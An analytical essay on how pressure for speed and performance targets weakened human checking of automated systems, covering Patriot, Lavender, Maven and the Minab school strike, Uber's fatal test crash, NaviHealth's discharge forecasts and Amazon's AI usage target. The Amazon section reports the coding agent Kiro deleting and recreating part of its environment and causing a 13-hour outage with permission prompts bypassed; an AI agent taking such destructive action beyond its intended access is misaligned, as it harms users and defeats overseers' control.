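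This precaution failed in the second accident. Electromagnetic interference made the Patriot system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only that the units below prepare. But those units were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile but found the F-18.

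Hawley counts 11 engagements in that war, so two mistakes make an error rate of 18%. A system can have this error rate and still seem extremely reliable. In an invented example, a system mistakes one friendly aircraft in 10,000 for a missile, 20,000 friendly flights pass within range, and the enemy fires nine missiles. The system will report nine real missiles and two false ones. It is right about 99.99% of friendly aircraft, but 18% of its alarms are wrong. A crew could be told truthfully that such a system almost never misidentifies a friendly aircraft, and so trust its alarms far too much.

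A board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the officer in the second accident. Hawley disagreed, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* describes the laboratory's assessment, which traced the crews' failings to decisions that designers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. On this evidence, the Army as an organisation let its standard slip and passed the lower standard on to the crews. The Army had good reason to use automatic mode against ballistic missiles, but not to trust it without question, since the main new evidence was one short war in which the close calls had ended well.

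The Army also had no clear written standard for judging its practice. Automated air defences had to operate under "positive human control", but Hawley writes that nobody ever clearly defined the term. Officials could claim to meet the requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the control station.

*Machine Failing* (2024) argues instead that flaws in how the military buys and develops software contributed to the Patriot accidents and to a US warship's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988. If so, more sceptical crews might not have been enough to prevent them. Hawley's account is compatible with this, since it also criticises fixing a system's requirements years before anyone uses it in the field. Hawley had an interest in showing that the Army ignored good advice, but the 1992 paper, at least, was written before the Patriot accidents. One of the Army's investigators said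 it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot".

After the second accident, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017, so at least one standard stayed stricter for more than a decade after an accident. The Army's own corrections were less complete. It acknowledged that the system could be wrong and taught crews to question its classifications, but it did not lengthen training much. In later tests, crews still made similar mistakes when events did not follow the script.

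### Lavender and the 90% sample

In Gaza, by contrast, journalists' sources describe an error rate that the Israeli army measured and then accepted. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) reported that Israel had used an AI system of that name to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as targets. The investigation relies on six Israeli intelligence officers, whom +972 Magazine (2024) identified only by initials. The reporters also shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024).

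Lavender was at first an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its targets by hand and found that it had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas 90% of the time. The army then authorised its sweeping use, and officers treated its output "as if it were a human decision", Abraham wrote.

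With a sample of 300 names, the margin of error around 90% is about 3.4 percentage points either way, so the army had a usable estimate of the error rate when it made the decision. Sources told Abraham that Lavender had marked 37,000 people, a figure that the Palestinian news site IMEMC also relayed. If 10% of those were errors, the army had accepted about 3,700 wrong names.

The sample measured only one kind of error. Someone affiliated with Hamas is not necessarily a lawful target, and may not be home when a bomb hits the house. Abraham's sources said that strikes sometimes hit homes when the target was elsewhere, because officers had not verified the information in real time. If 90% of the names were right and 80% of the intended people were at home, only 72% of strikes would hit a correctly identified target. That figure does not account for anyone else in the building.

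Human review did little to reduce these errors. One source said that officers normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to confirm that the person was male. According to Abraham's account, the army did not require them to examine the raw intelligence or find out why Lavender had marked someone. This check could catch a woman marked by mistake but not a man with only a loose connection to an armed group, so in the checking formula, d, the chance that a check finds an error, was close to zero for most of the errors that mattered.

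At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At half an hour each, the review would take 18,500 hours, or about five weeks for a hundred analysts working 40 hours a week. A large army could therefore have done a better check, but it would have delayed strikes.

Officers were under heavy pressure not to delay. One told Abraham, "Whatever you can, you bomb." Another, identified as B., said that superiors kept demanding more targets, and that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days when it didn't have enough. B. also said that the number of people Lavender marked depended on the threshold staff set, and that a broader definition of a Hamas operative brought in police officers and civil defence workers.

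This is unusually direct testimony that pressure for results lowered an acceptance threshold. It also undermines the 90% figure, which applied only to the threshold in use when staff took the sample. Suppose 20,000 people score above the original threshold and 90% of them are correctly marked. If lowering the threshold adds 17,000 people, of whom 70% are correctly marked, errors rise from 2,000 to 7,100 and accuracy falls to 81%. An officer relying on the old sample would not know that the error rate had almost doubled.

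But B.'s account is one person's recollection, and nobody has published logs of the daily threshold. If the threshold dropped on days without targets and recovered afterwards, it changed with the pressure rather than falling permanently.

The Israeli military denied the central claims. It said it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. In the Philadelphia Inquirer's (2024) summary of the military's position, the computer's data was only advisory and people still made the key decisions.

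The military's description of human control and the sources' description of a "rubber stamp" may conflict partly because the military was describing its written rules and the sources were describing practice. A rule can require an independent examination even if officers routinely spend only 20 seconds on it. But this doesn't explain the whole conflict, because the sources also said that the army itself had approved adopting Lavender's lists without a thorough check.

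An analyst writing for RUSI, a British defence think tank, had earlier thought that the Israeli system Gospel played a more limited role in targeting, but reports on another system, Lavender, challenged many of the analyst's assumptions. The analyst's article, *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, concludes that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but also that outsiders can't fully verify the claims without access to the systems. 4S's *The Algorithmically Accelerated Killing Machine* notes that Israeli spokesman Daniel Hagari acknowledged an emphasis on damage rather than accuracy, though he was describing the bombing in general and not Lavender.

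If the sources are right, senior commanders were responsible for most of the loosening of standards. The army approved Lavender's lists, dropped the requirement for a thorough check and raised the number of civilians that a strike was allowed to kill. Its new evidence about the tool was a sample that showed an error rate of 10%, and nothing in the reports suggests that the earlier, slower process had been as inaccurate. The army therefore knew from the sample how much risk it was taking, but the sample didn't justify a lower standard. The officers' 20-second reviews were within what their superiors allowed, so they are weak evidence that the officers themselves lowered their standards. Most of the testimony is about the early part of the war and doesn't establish how long the looser standard lasted.

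### Maven's early years

Project Maven, the Pentagon's main effort to use AI in targeting, began in 2017 with software that looks for people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after protests, and the software company Palantir took its place. Palantir's platform, the Maven Smart System, combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one screen. It also classifies targets and recommends weapons, according to Air Force Times.

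In 2024 Bloomberg reported that analysts in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that Katrina Manson's 2026 book, *Project Maven*, puts the accuracy of the first generation of the software below 30% in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes below 10%. Both accounts describe older software than the version the United States used in Iran in 2026, for which there seems to be no public accuracy figure.

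A recogniser like Maven that is right 60% of the time can still be useful if it points to things analysts overlooked and they check each one. But analysts should not defer to it when they disagree. If an analyst is right 84% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and the two make errors independently, Maven would be right in only about 22% of their disagreements. Even if hurry cut the analyst's accuracy to 65%, Maven would be right in about 45% of disagreements.

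An accuracy score for detecting vehicles also leaves out the most serious mistakes. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who later told the American broadcaster NPR that they were on their way home from work at an olive press. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven detected the vehicle correctly, but if Barakat's account is true, people made a wrong assumption about the men inside.

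Shabibi's investigation for the monitoring group Airwars also compared US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Airwars recorded 64 alleged strikes in the two years before and 153 in the two years after. Its minimum count of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79. About one strike in seven reportedly killed or injured civilians before Maven, and more than one in five did afterwards.

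Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from a higher death toll per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to a little over one in five (about 32 of 153), but this could be chance. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, a gap at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time.

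*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) can't establish that Maven caused any of the increase. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The study concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or improved accuracy. The data support that conclusion, which is more modest than the headline might suggest.

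Leaders clearly chose a looser threshold when they changed the near-certainty rule, but the evidence about the people using Maven is thinner. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. Manson writes that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high" there. The checking formula predicts this looseness when operators count the risk to their own mission and leave out most of the loss to civilians. But Carroll was describing conditions from the beginning of Maven's use in Somalia, so his remark doesn't show that standards slipped over time.

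### Speed as written policy

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...". In AI research, alignment usually means how well a system's behaviour matches what people want from it, but the strategy does not define the term.

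The strategy requires the department's AI office to set metrics for how quickly seven leading projects deploy their software and how short their operational cycles are, and to report the results to senior officials every month. The office also ranks a wider group of projects by "speed and impact". Suppliers must be able to deliver their latest models within 30 days of public release, and this is a primary criterion for future purchases. Funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects missions.

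The memo lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by law. The memo does not require that waivers get the extra review NASA's went through, that they expire, or that anyone count how many are in force. The official who sets up the board also receives the monthly reports on speed, so the board offers none of the protection of an independent tester.

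There is a reasonable argument for haste. If an enemy gains an advantage while the department tests a tool, the delay can cost lives too. Let D be the loss from waiting, p the chance that the tool makes a serious error, and L the loss from that error. Fielding the tool early is better when

p × L < D

Whether this holds depends on the tool. L is small for an assistant that drafts office memos, so an early release may well be sensible, but L can be hundreds of lives for software that helps choose what to bomb. The same strategy covers both a chatbot for three million staff and AI agents for "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. It sets no error rate for any of these tools at which the preference for speed stops applying.

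The 30-day rule also limits how much evidence anyone can gather about a new model. To show with 95% confidence that a tool is wrong less than once in 1,000 cases, testers need about 3,000 cases without an error. They would have to complete 100 a day from the day of release, with no time for installation. Automated tests could run that many, but finding 3,000 realistic targeting problems with known answers would be much harder.

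In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's office for operational testing to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size. The Trump administration also dropped much of a 2022 plan for preventing civilian casualties, which had added civilian mapping and investigations after strikes, according to Newswav's *Trump officials scrapped Pentagon blueprint to avoid civilian war casualties*. Critics of the plan said the military already followed the laws of war and that the extra steps made it less effective.

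All of these were open decisions by people with the authority to make them. They can still amount to erosion, because written policy can lower a standard just as practice can. Hegseth's stated evidence was that AI models are "becoming smarter and more robust every day". Commercial models had improved quickly, which could justify using them more widely. But that improvement is weak evidence of how often a particular system misidentifies a building, and the memo contains no measurement of that.

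### The school in Minab

Seven weeks after the memo, on 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Maven helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as had been possible before, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. One of the targets was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab.

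The strike came at about 10:45 a.m., around an hour after the bombing began, according to an Iranian governor quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds. Estimates of the death toll range from about 150 to 175. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that 156 civilians died, including 120 children.

The school building had once been part of a neighbouring military base. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that a fence separated the two by 2016 at the latest, but the intelligence behind the strike still included the school as part of the base. Orenstein's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) also points to an outdated target code that nobody had verified. The error would have been easy to find, because the school had its own website and satellite images showed its playgrounds.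 According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets but missed*, an analyst had recorded that the building was a school, but the military's databases were not connected and the note did not stop the strike.

Reports disagree about how much of the blame belongs to AI. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who traced the error to people. Military experts told Semafor that the site had probably come from a target list that the US had compiled over decades and military lawyers had also reviewed. People would normally have rechecked the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seemed wrong, they could have asked for software to compare older and newer satellite images. It was unclear whether anyone did.

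In September 2026, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review of a strike on an Iranian school. They named over-reliance on AI as one of several causes, alongside flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays these findings, but its headline overstates them by naming only AI.

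Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's September 2026 article *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Much of the early coverage focused on whether Claude, an Anthropic language model that Maven reportedly used, had made up information. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that the company did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. The historian Kevin Baker thought this focus was mistaken. In a Guardian passage quoted by techyes, he wrote, "A chatbot did not kill those children," and blamed the outdated database and the speed of the system built around it.

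Stale data and over-reliance on AI are compatible explanations. An outdated entry leads to a strike only if every later check misses it, and people may check less carefully if they assume that software has already compared the sources. Maven could have worked as designed and still contributed, so Palantir's statement and the officials' criticism could both be true.

Striking more targets leads to more mistakes even if nobody becomes less careful. Suppose 1% of the entries on a target list are out of date and reviewers catch 80% of those. At 100 strikes a day, a military would hit one wrong target every five days on average. At 1,000 strikes a day, it would hit two every day. To strike ten times as many targets without hitting more wrong ones, it would have to cut its error rate per target to a tenth of what it was. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time to review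 each target was extremely short and that mistakes would follow.

Urgency may not have required such short reviews in Minab. The school was a fixed building, its status had changed about a decade earlier, and the United States helped choose the day the war began. If comparing a site with a public map takes ten minutes, 21 people could check 1,000 sites in one eight-hour shift. Reviewers would have been short of time mainly because of decisions about staffing and how many targets to hit on the first day.

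Senior leaders made those decisions. The memo probably had little to do with the faulty entry, which had been out of date for years, under several administrations, before Hegseth signed the memo. It is unknown whether reviewers had also become less careful. Finding out would require comparing how long they spent on each target and how many they rejected with records from earlier campaigns. Without such records, "over-reliance on AI" could mean that reviewers skipped checks they had time for, or that commanders replaced the reviewers with software.

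### What changed afterwards

US Central Command, which ran the campaign, has since revised its procedures. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military also uses more public information and has stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

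Maven still can't correct the official databases, so an outdated entry stays there until a person changes it. The new flags also depend on someone having time to follow them up. None of the reported changes limits how many targets the command may approve in a day or sets an error rate above which it must stop.

The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November 2026, nine months after the strike. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reported that investigators had interviewed service members but that the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, although Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. More than 120 House members asked in March whether Maven had identified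 the school as a target. Central Command had already declined to comment on the role of AI.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether a person or a machine makes a decision matters less than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". The US military may not be able to do that check for AI. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a spokesperson said in March that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes. If so, it can't compare how often strikes go wrong with and without AI, or tell whether AI-assisted strikes go wrong more or less often than when Maven was new.

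## What happens when companies tie performance targets to an automated tool?

Companies often turn production pressure into numerical targets, which may specify how far a self-driving car should go without help, how closely staff should follow a forecast, or how many engineers should use a coding tool each week. Even a target that doesn't cover checking can discourage people from checking the tool, because correcting it may count against them.

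Let t be what a correction costs the operator in missed targets. A check that finds an error now saves L − t instead of L, so the acceptance threshold becomes

p* = c / (d × (L − t))

In the earlier example, a ten-minute check finds 80% of errors and each undetected error wastes 1,000 minutes, so checking is worthwhile only if the tool's error rate is above 1.25%. If missing the target feels as bad to the operator as losing 900 minutes, that threshold rises to 12.5%. Once missing the target feels at least as bad as letting an error through, no check is worth making, however often the tool is wrong. A target that only rewards people for using a tool doesn't discourage checking in this way, though it may leave them with more output to check.

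### Uber's single operator

In 2017 Uber was testing self-driving cars on public roads in Tempe, Arizona, and elsewhere. In each car, one person sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, and another recorded unusual events on a laptop. The fullest account of what went wrong is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US federal board that investigates transport accidents.

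Uber's self-driving cars were well behind those of its rivals. Business Insider reported that they struggled to meet a target of 13 miles per intervention by a backup driver, while Waymo and General Motors had reported over 5,500 and 1,200 miles in California. Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's new chief executive, had reportedly considered closing the programme. Seven current and former employees told Business Insider that the programme's leaders hoped to win him over with a smooth demonstration ride around April 2018. Morris (2018) reports in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* that Uber also planned to start a self-driving service in Arizona by December.

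Miles per intervention is a risky target because a driver can improve the figure by intervening less. Suppose that over 1,300 miles, a car makes 100 mistakes that call for a person to take over. A driver who catches all of them records 13 miles per intervention, and a driver who misses half records 26. A whistleblower quoted in The Truth About Cars' *Uber Whistleblower* (2019) warned that the measure gave drivers a reason not to step in when the car was unsafe. Uber later acknowledged that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives".

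In September and October 2017, Uber cut the crew in its self-driving cars from two people to one. It told the NTSB that this let it run more cars, and that a new tablet had made recording events simple enough for the driver to do alone. The change helped Uber double the miles it could log with the same two people, according to Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*. But the driver now had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and easier recording was not evidence that the car needed less watching.

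In November, a product document called for no more than one "bad experience" per ride in a planned year-end demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced that they were turning off the car's emergency manoeuvres, so the cars lost some of their ability to brake in an emergency. The engineers said this was for safety, because braking hard for a false alarm could endanger other drivers and the person at the wheel would deal with real threats. Matousek and Bort report in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term* that a desire to impress Khosrowshahi was part of the motive. The timing fits that account but doesn't confirm it, because the software was immature and did react to things that weren't there.

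By the time of the crash, Uber's software waited one second for the operator to act if avoiding a collision required braking harder than a set limit. If braking within the limit could no longer prevent the collision, the software did not brake hard just to soften the impact. Volvo, which made the cars, had fitted its own emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars and brake commands could conflict. Volvo later simulated the Tempe crash with its emergency braking on. The simulated car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

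All this left the operator as the main protection, yet Uber did little to find out whether operators were watching the road. Its cars had cameras facing the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. It kept records of the violations but not of how many recordings supervisors had reviewed, so it could not work out how common violations were. Supervisors also usually checked recordings after a report that someone had broken a rule, rather than at random.

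On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded the record of where she had been. It also could not predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect this. The software recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone, looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

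The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and also blamed Uber's poor oversight and its failure to guard against automation complacency. The operator had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, far more than any sensible division of attention would allow, which fits the idea of complacency. But complacency explains less than it seems to, because research ties it to automation that rarely fails, and Uber's cars often needed help. The lack of a second operator may have mattered as much, because a colleague in the passenger seat would have noticed the television show. The NTSB described the second operator as both another pair of eyes and a reminder of the first operator's responsibilities.

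The engineers who restricted the braking were relying on the operator to stay alert, just after managers had made that harder. One engineer told Business Insider that teams often didn't know when another team had disabled a feature. Rasmussen found the same kind of interaction between separate groups' decisions behind the Zeebrugge ferry disaster.

### A forecast that became a limit

At NaviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth bought in 2020, managers reportedly set a target for how closely staff should match an algorithm. NaviHealth manages care after a hospital stay for Medicare Advantage plans, which are private versions of the US public health insurance for older and disabled people. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of six million others and forecasts when the patient can leave a nursing home. The health news site STAT investigated it in a 2023 series, which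 appears on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page.

NaviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the forecast, according to documents that STAT obtained. It cut the margin to 1% in 2023, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Staff who strayed from the forecast risked losing their jobs, STAT wrote in its summary for the Online Journalism Awards. The complaint in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al* (2023), a lawsuit by patients' families, also alleges the 1% target, but it cites STAT's reporting, so it isn't fully independent evidence.

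nH Predict forecast a stay of 16.6 days for an 85-year-old woman with a shattered shoulder. She was a patient before either target, and her insurer was another company that had hired NaviHealth. On a forecast like hers, a 3% margin is about 12 hours and a 1% margin is about four. If the target applied to an average across patients, a case manager could let one stay longer by sending others home sooner. But one patient who stayed two months past the forecast would use up the 1% margin for about 360 patients with forecasts like hers.

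NaviHealth had published no studies of how well its forecasts worked, though a narrower margin might make sense if they had become more accurate. The target also made the forecasts harder to test. If a patient goes home because staff ended coverage on the forecast date, the length of the stay matches the forecast whether or not the patient was ready. An algorithm could therefore look almost perfectly accurate while being badly wrong about recovery.

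After Dolores Millam broke a leg in 2020, the algorithm predicted a 15-day nursing home stay, although her doctor had ordered her to keep weight off the leg for at least six weeks. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, stopped paying a few days after the forecast date, when staff were still moving her with a hoist. She stayed without coverage and went home after nearly three months with a bill of almost $40,000. She lost two appeals before a judge ruled that the insurer should pay in full. Her case shows how following a forecast can harm a patient, but it happened before the 3% and 1% targets, so it isn't evidence of what tightening them did.

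NaviHealth told STAT that it did not use the tool to make coverage decisions and that the forecast was a guide to the care a patient might need. UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that the lawsuit had no merit and that it based decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. A company can have a rule that the forecast is only a guide and still penalise staff who depart from it. In the formula, an employee who fears dismissal has a very large t, so even an obvious mismatch between the forecast and the patient may not be worth raising.

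The lawsuit claims that more than 90% of appealed denials based on nH Predict are reversed. That figure covers only the denials patients appealed, though many people have repeated it as a "90% error rate". Only about 0.2% of patients appealed, according to the complaint as summarised in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The error rate could then be anywhere from 0.18%, if the other 9,980 denials were all correct, to 99.98%, if they were all wrong.

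Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so 90% is probably too high for denials in general. Some reversals may also rest on information that the insurer didn't have at first. But Millam's two failed appeals show that a denial can survive review and still be wrong. Appeals also provide no information about forecasts that were too long. Across all Medicare Advantage insurers and types of care in 2023, patients appealed about 12% of denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, so insurers or reviewers reversed about one denial in ten. That rate is a more useful minimum, but it is weak evidence about nH Predict in particular. Independent doctors could estimate the tool's error rate to within about six percentage points by reviewing 300 of its denials chosen at random.

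UnitedHealth did change part of its practice. STAT (2023) reported that in November 2023 managers abruptly told reviewers to use more of their own discretion and stop following separate internal rules that had kept some patients from getting any nursing-home care. By then, lawmakers were asking questions and Medicare was about to start auditing insurers' denials. The Goldsmith Awards' *Denied by AI* page credits STAT's series with prompting new federal rules, but regulators had proposed limits on insurers' private criteria in December 2022, before the first story appeared. These sources don't show what happened to the 1% target.

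The lawsuit was still going in late September 2026, almost three years after the families filed it. According to Potter, a critic of the industry, it had survived a major challenge and forced UnitedHealth to hand over internal information. That information could show whether the company ever compared the forecasts with how patients recovered.

### A usage target at Amazon

Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and managers tracked the figure closely, according to AI Productivity, a website that drew on the Financial Times. The target did not measure what developers did with the AI's output.

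In mid-December 2025, engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a cost calculator for customers of AWS, the company's cloud business. The calculator was down for 13 hours, according to a copy of the Financial Times story *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. Kiro had deleted and recreated part of its environment. Tech Brew (2026) wrote that Kiro "took down AWS", which makes the failure sound much larger than it was.

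In another Financial Times story, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon called the incident "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". Kiro requests authorisation before acting by default, but the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. This explanation is plausible, and it also describes a practice that differed from the written standard, as happens when people switch off an agent's permission prompts. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent work without intervention in at least two outages, which were "small, but entirely predictable".

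In March 2026 Amazon called a large group of engineers to a meeting about recent outages at its online store. A briefing note described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). According to the note, junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer's approval for such changes. Amazon already reviewed code, but a separate approval for AI-assisted work was new, as The Decoder pointed out.

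Amazon disputed much of this. It told Fortune (2026) that the meeting was a regular weekly one, that only one of the incidents was related to AI, and that none involved code written by AI. An incident can involve AI without involving AI-written code, for instance if an engineer follows bad advice from an assistant. Amazon also said that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior approval for AI-assisted changes, which contradicts the note as reported. The two accounts could both be true if the rule covered only some teams, but that is a guess.

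By April, Steve Tarcza, a director at Amazon Stores, was saying that "Nothing ships without someone looking at it and validating it," according to *Amazon's Internal Probe*, a blog post by the software company SoftwareSeni. The post also reports that Amazon had introduced mandatory peer review for access to its live systems. So Amazon did add checks, though the senior approval rule remains in dispute.

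The link between the 80% target and the outages is weak. A developer could meet the target by asking an assistant one question a week, even if they rejected the answer. If the target contributed to the outages, it more likely did so by increasing the number of changes to review. A senior engineer with ten hours a week for reviews can give 30 changes 20 minutes each. If AI doubles the number of changes, each gets ten minutes, and the reviewer may catch fewer errors even if they are just as careful.

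A count of AI-related outages can't show whether AI made the software less reliable. If 60% of changes were AI-assisted and caused 60% of the outages, they would be no riskier than the rest. Amazon would need to compare outages per thousand changes, with and without AI, for changes of similar importance. It may have those figures, but it has publicly reported only the number of incidents.

### Who pays for the errors

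In all three companies, managers set the target, but the losses fell on different people.

| | Who set the threshold | Who bore most of the loss | What the company tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Managers cut the crew and engineers limited braking | A pedestrian | Miles per intervention, and phone violations without a count of checks |
| UnitedHealth | Managers, according to STAT's documents | Patients and their families | How closely stays matched forecasts |
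| Amazon | Managers set the usage goal, while permissions determined what the agent could do | Amazon and its customers | Weekly use of AI, and outages |

Amazon seems to have corrected itself fastest, within a few months and after fairly small failures. Outages are easy to notice, and an online store loses sales during them. A nursing-home patient who leaves too early costs the insurer nothing that month and may never appeal, so the company sees only the savings unless someone looks for such patients. That would explain why UnitedHealth reportedly tightened its target for following the forecast while appeals were rising across the industry.

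Three cases can't establish this pattern, especially since all three became known because something went wrong. They also differ in how well they fit the definition of erosion. Uber's decision to drop the second operator fits best, because the company openly relaxed its own rule without evidence that the car had improved. If STAT's documents are accurate, NaviHealth gave its staff less and less room to act on what they saw in the patient, again without published evidence that the forecasts were reliable enough to justify it. It isn't clear that the usual amount of checking fell at Amazon.

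### Why Uber tightened its standard

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after Herzberg's death and did not resume until 20 December 2018. It then put two people back in each car. When the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the recording. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and Uber's software no longer waited before braking. Uber also created a safety department independent of the development teams and let any employee ask for testing to stop.

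The pressure for results remained. Rivals had kept testing, and the unit was reportedly spending $600 million a year. Internal documents described by Business Insider show that in September 2018 its senior managers still wanted a prominent public demonstration by 2019. Yet when the cars returned three months later, they were limited to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and 25 mph, down from 45 mph before the crash.

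One reason is that Uber could no longer set the threshold alone. Arizona's governor had suspended its testing there, and it needed Pennsylvania's authorisation to start again. The losses now fell on Uber too, since it had settled with Herzberg's family and kept its cars off the road for nine months. Khosrowshahi told staff "we have screwed up", according to Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*. An outside review recommended unannounced checks on operators, and the new cameras recorded operators' attention continuously, replacing occasional spot-checks.

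Some of the safeguards also caused fewer problems than Uber had assumed. Changing the frequency of its own radars stopped them interfering with Volvo's, and the two companies worked out which system's brake commands should take priority. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the one-second delay, at least at 25 mph. The engineers' original worry may still have been justified at higher speeds and with the older software, but Uber had options other than accepting sudden stops or having no emergency braking at all.

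GM's Cruise, a competitor, kept two safety drivers in each car when Uber had cut to one, according to Fortune (2019). GM reported 1,200 miles per intervention, about 90 times Uber's goal. The comparison is rough because companies counted interventions differently, but by the checking formula, Uber needed a second person more than Cruise did. It is unclear why Cruise kept two. Cruise had safety problems of its own, and California suspended its driverless permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Still, its practice in 2018 suggests that competition alone did not force Uber to use a single operator.

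Uber's stricter rules were still in place when the NTSB finished its report in November 2019. The company expected its new safety management system to be fully working by 2024, but in December 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving unit. Nobody found out whether Uber would have kept the rules if it had gone back to running 40 cars at 45 mph with a launch date to meet.

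## Have AI developers relaxed their safety requirements to keep up with rivals?

Uber needed Pennsylvania's permission to put its cars back on the road, but the companies that build the most capable AI models still write most of their own safety standards. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund on the website of the research organisation GovAI.

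These policies deal with catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Each policy lists abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards it would then need. Some policies also had a *stop rule*, a condition fixed in advance under which use of a system must halt or be restricted. Outsiders can compare versions of the written standard because companies publish the revisions. The working standard, meaning how carefully a company tests its models in practice, is much harder to see.

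### Anthropic's promise to pause

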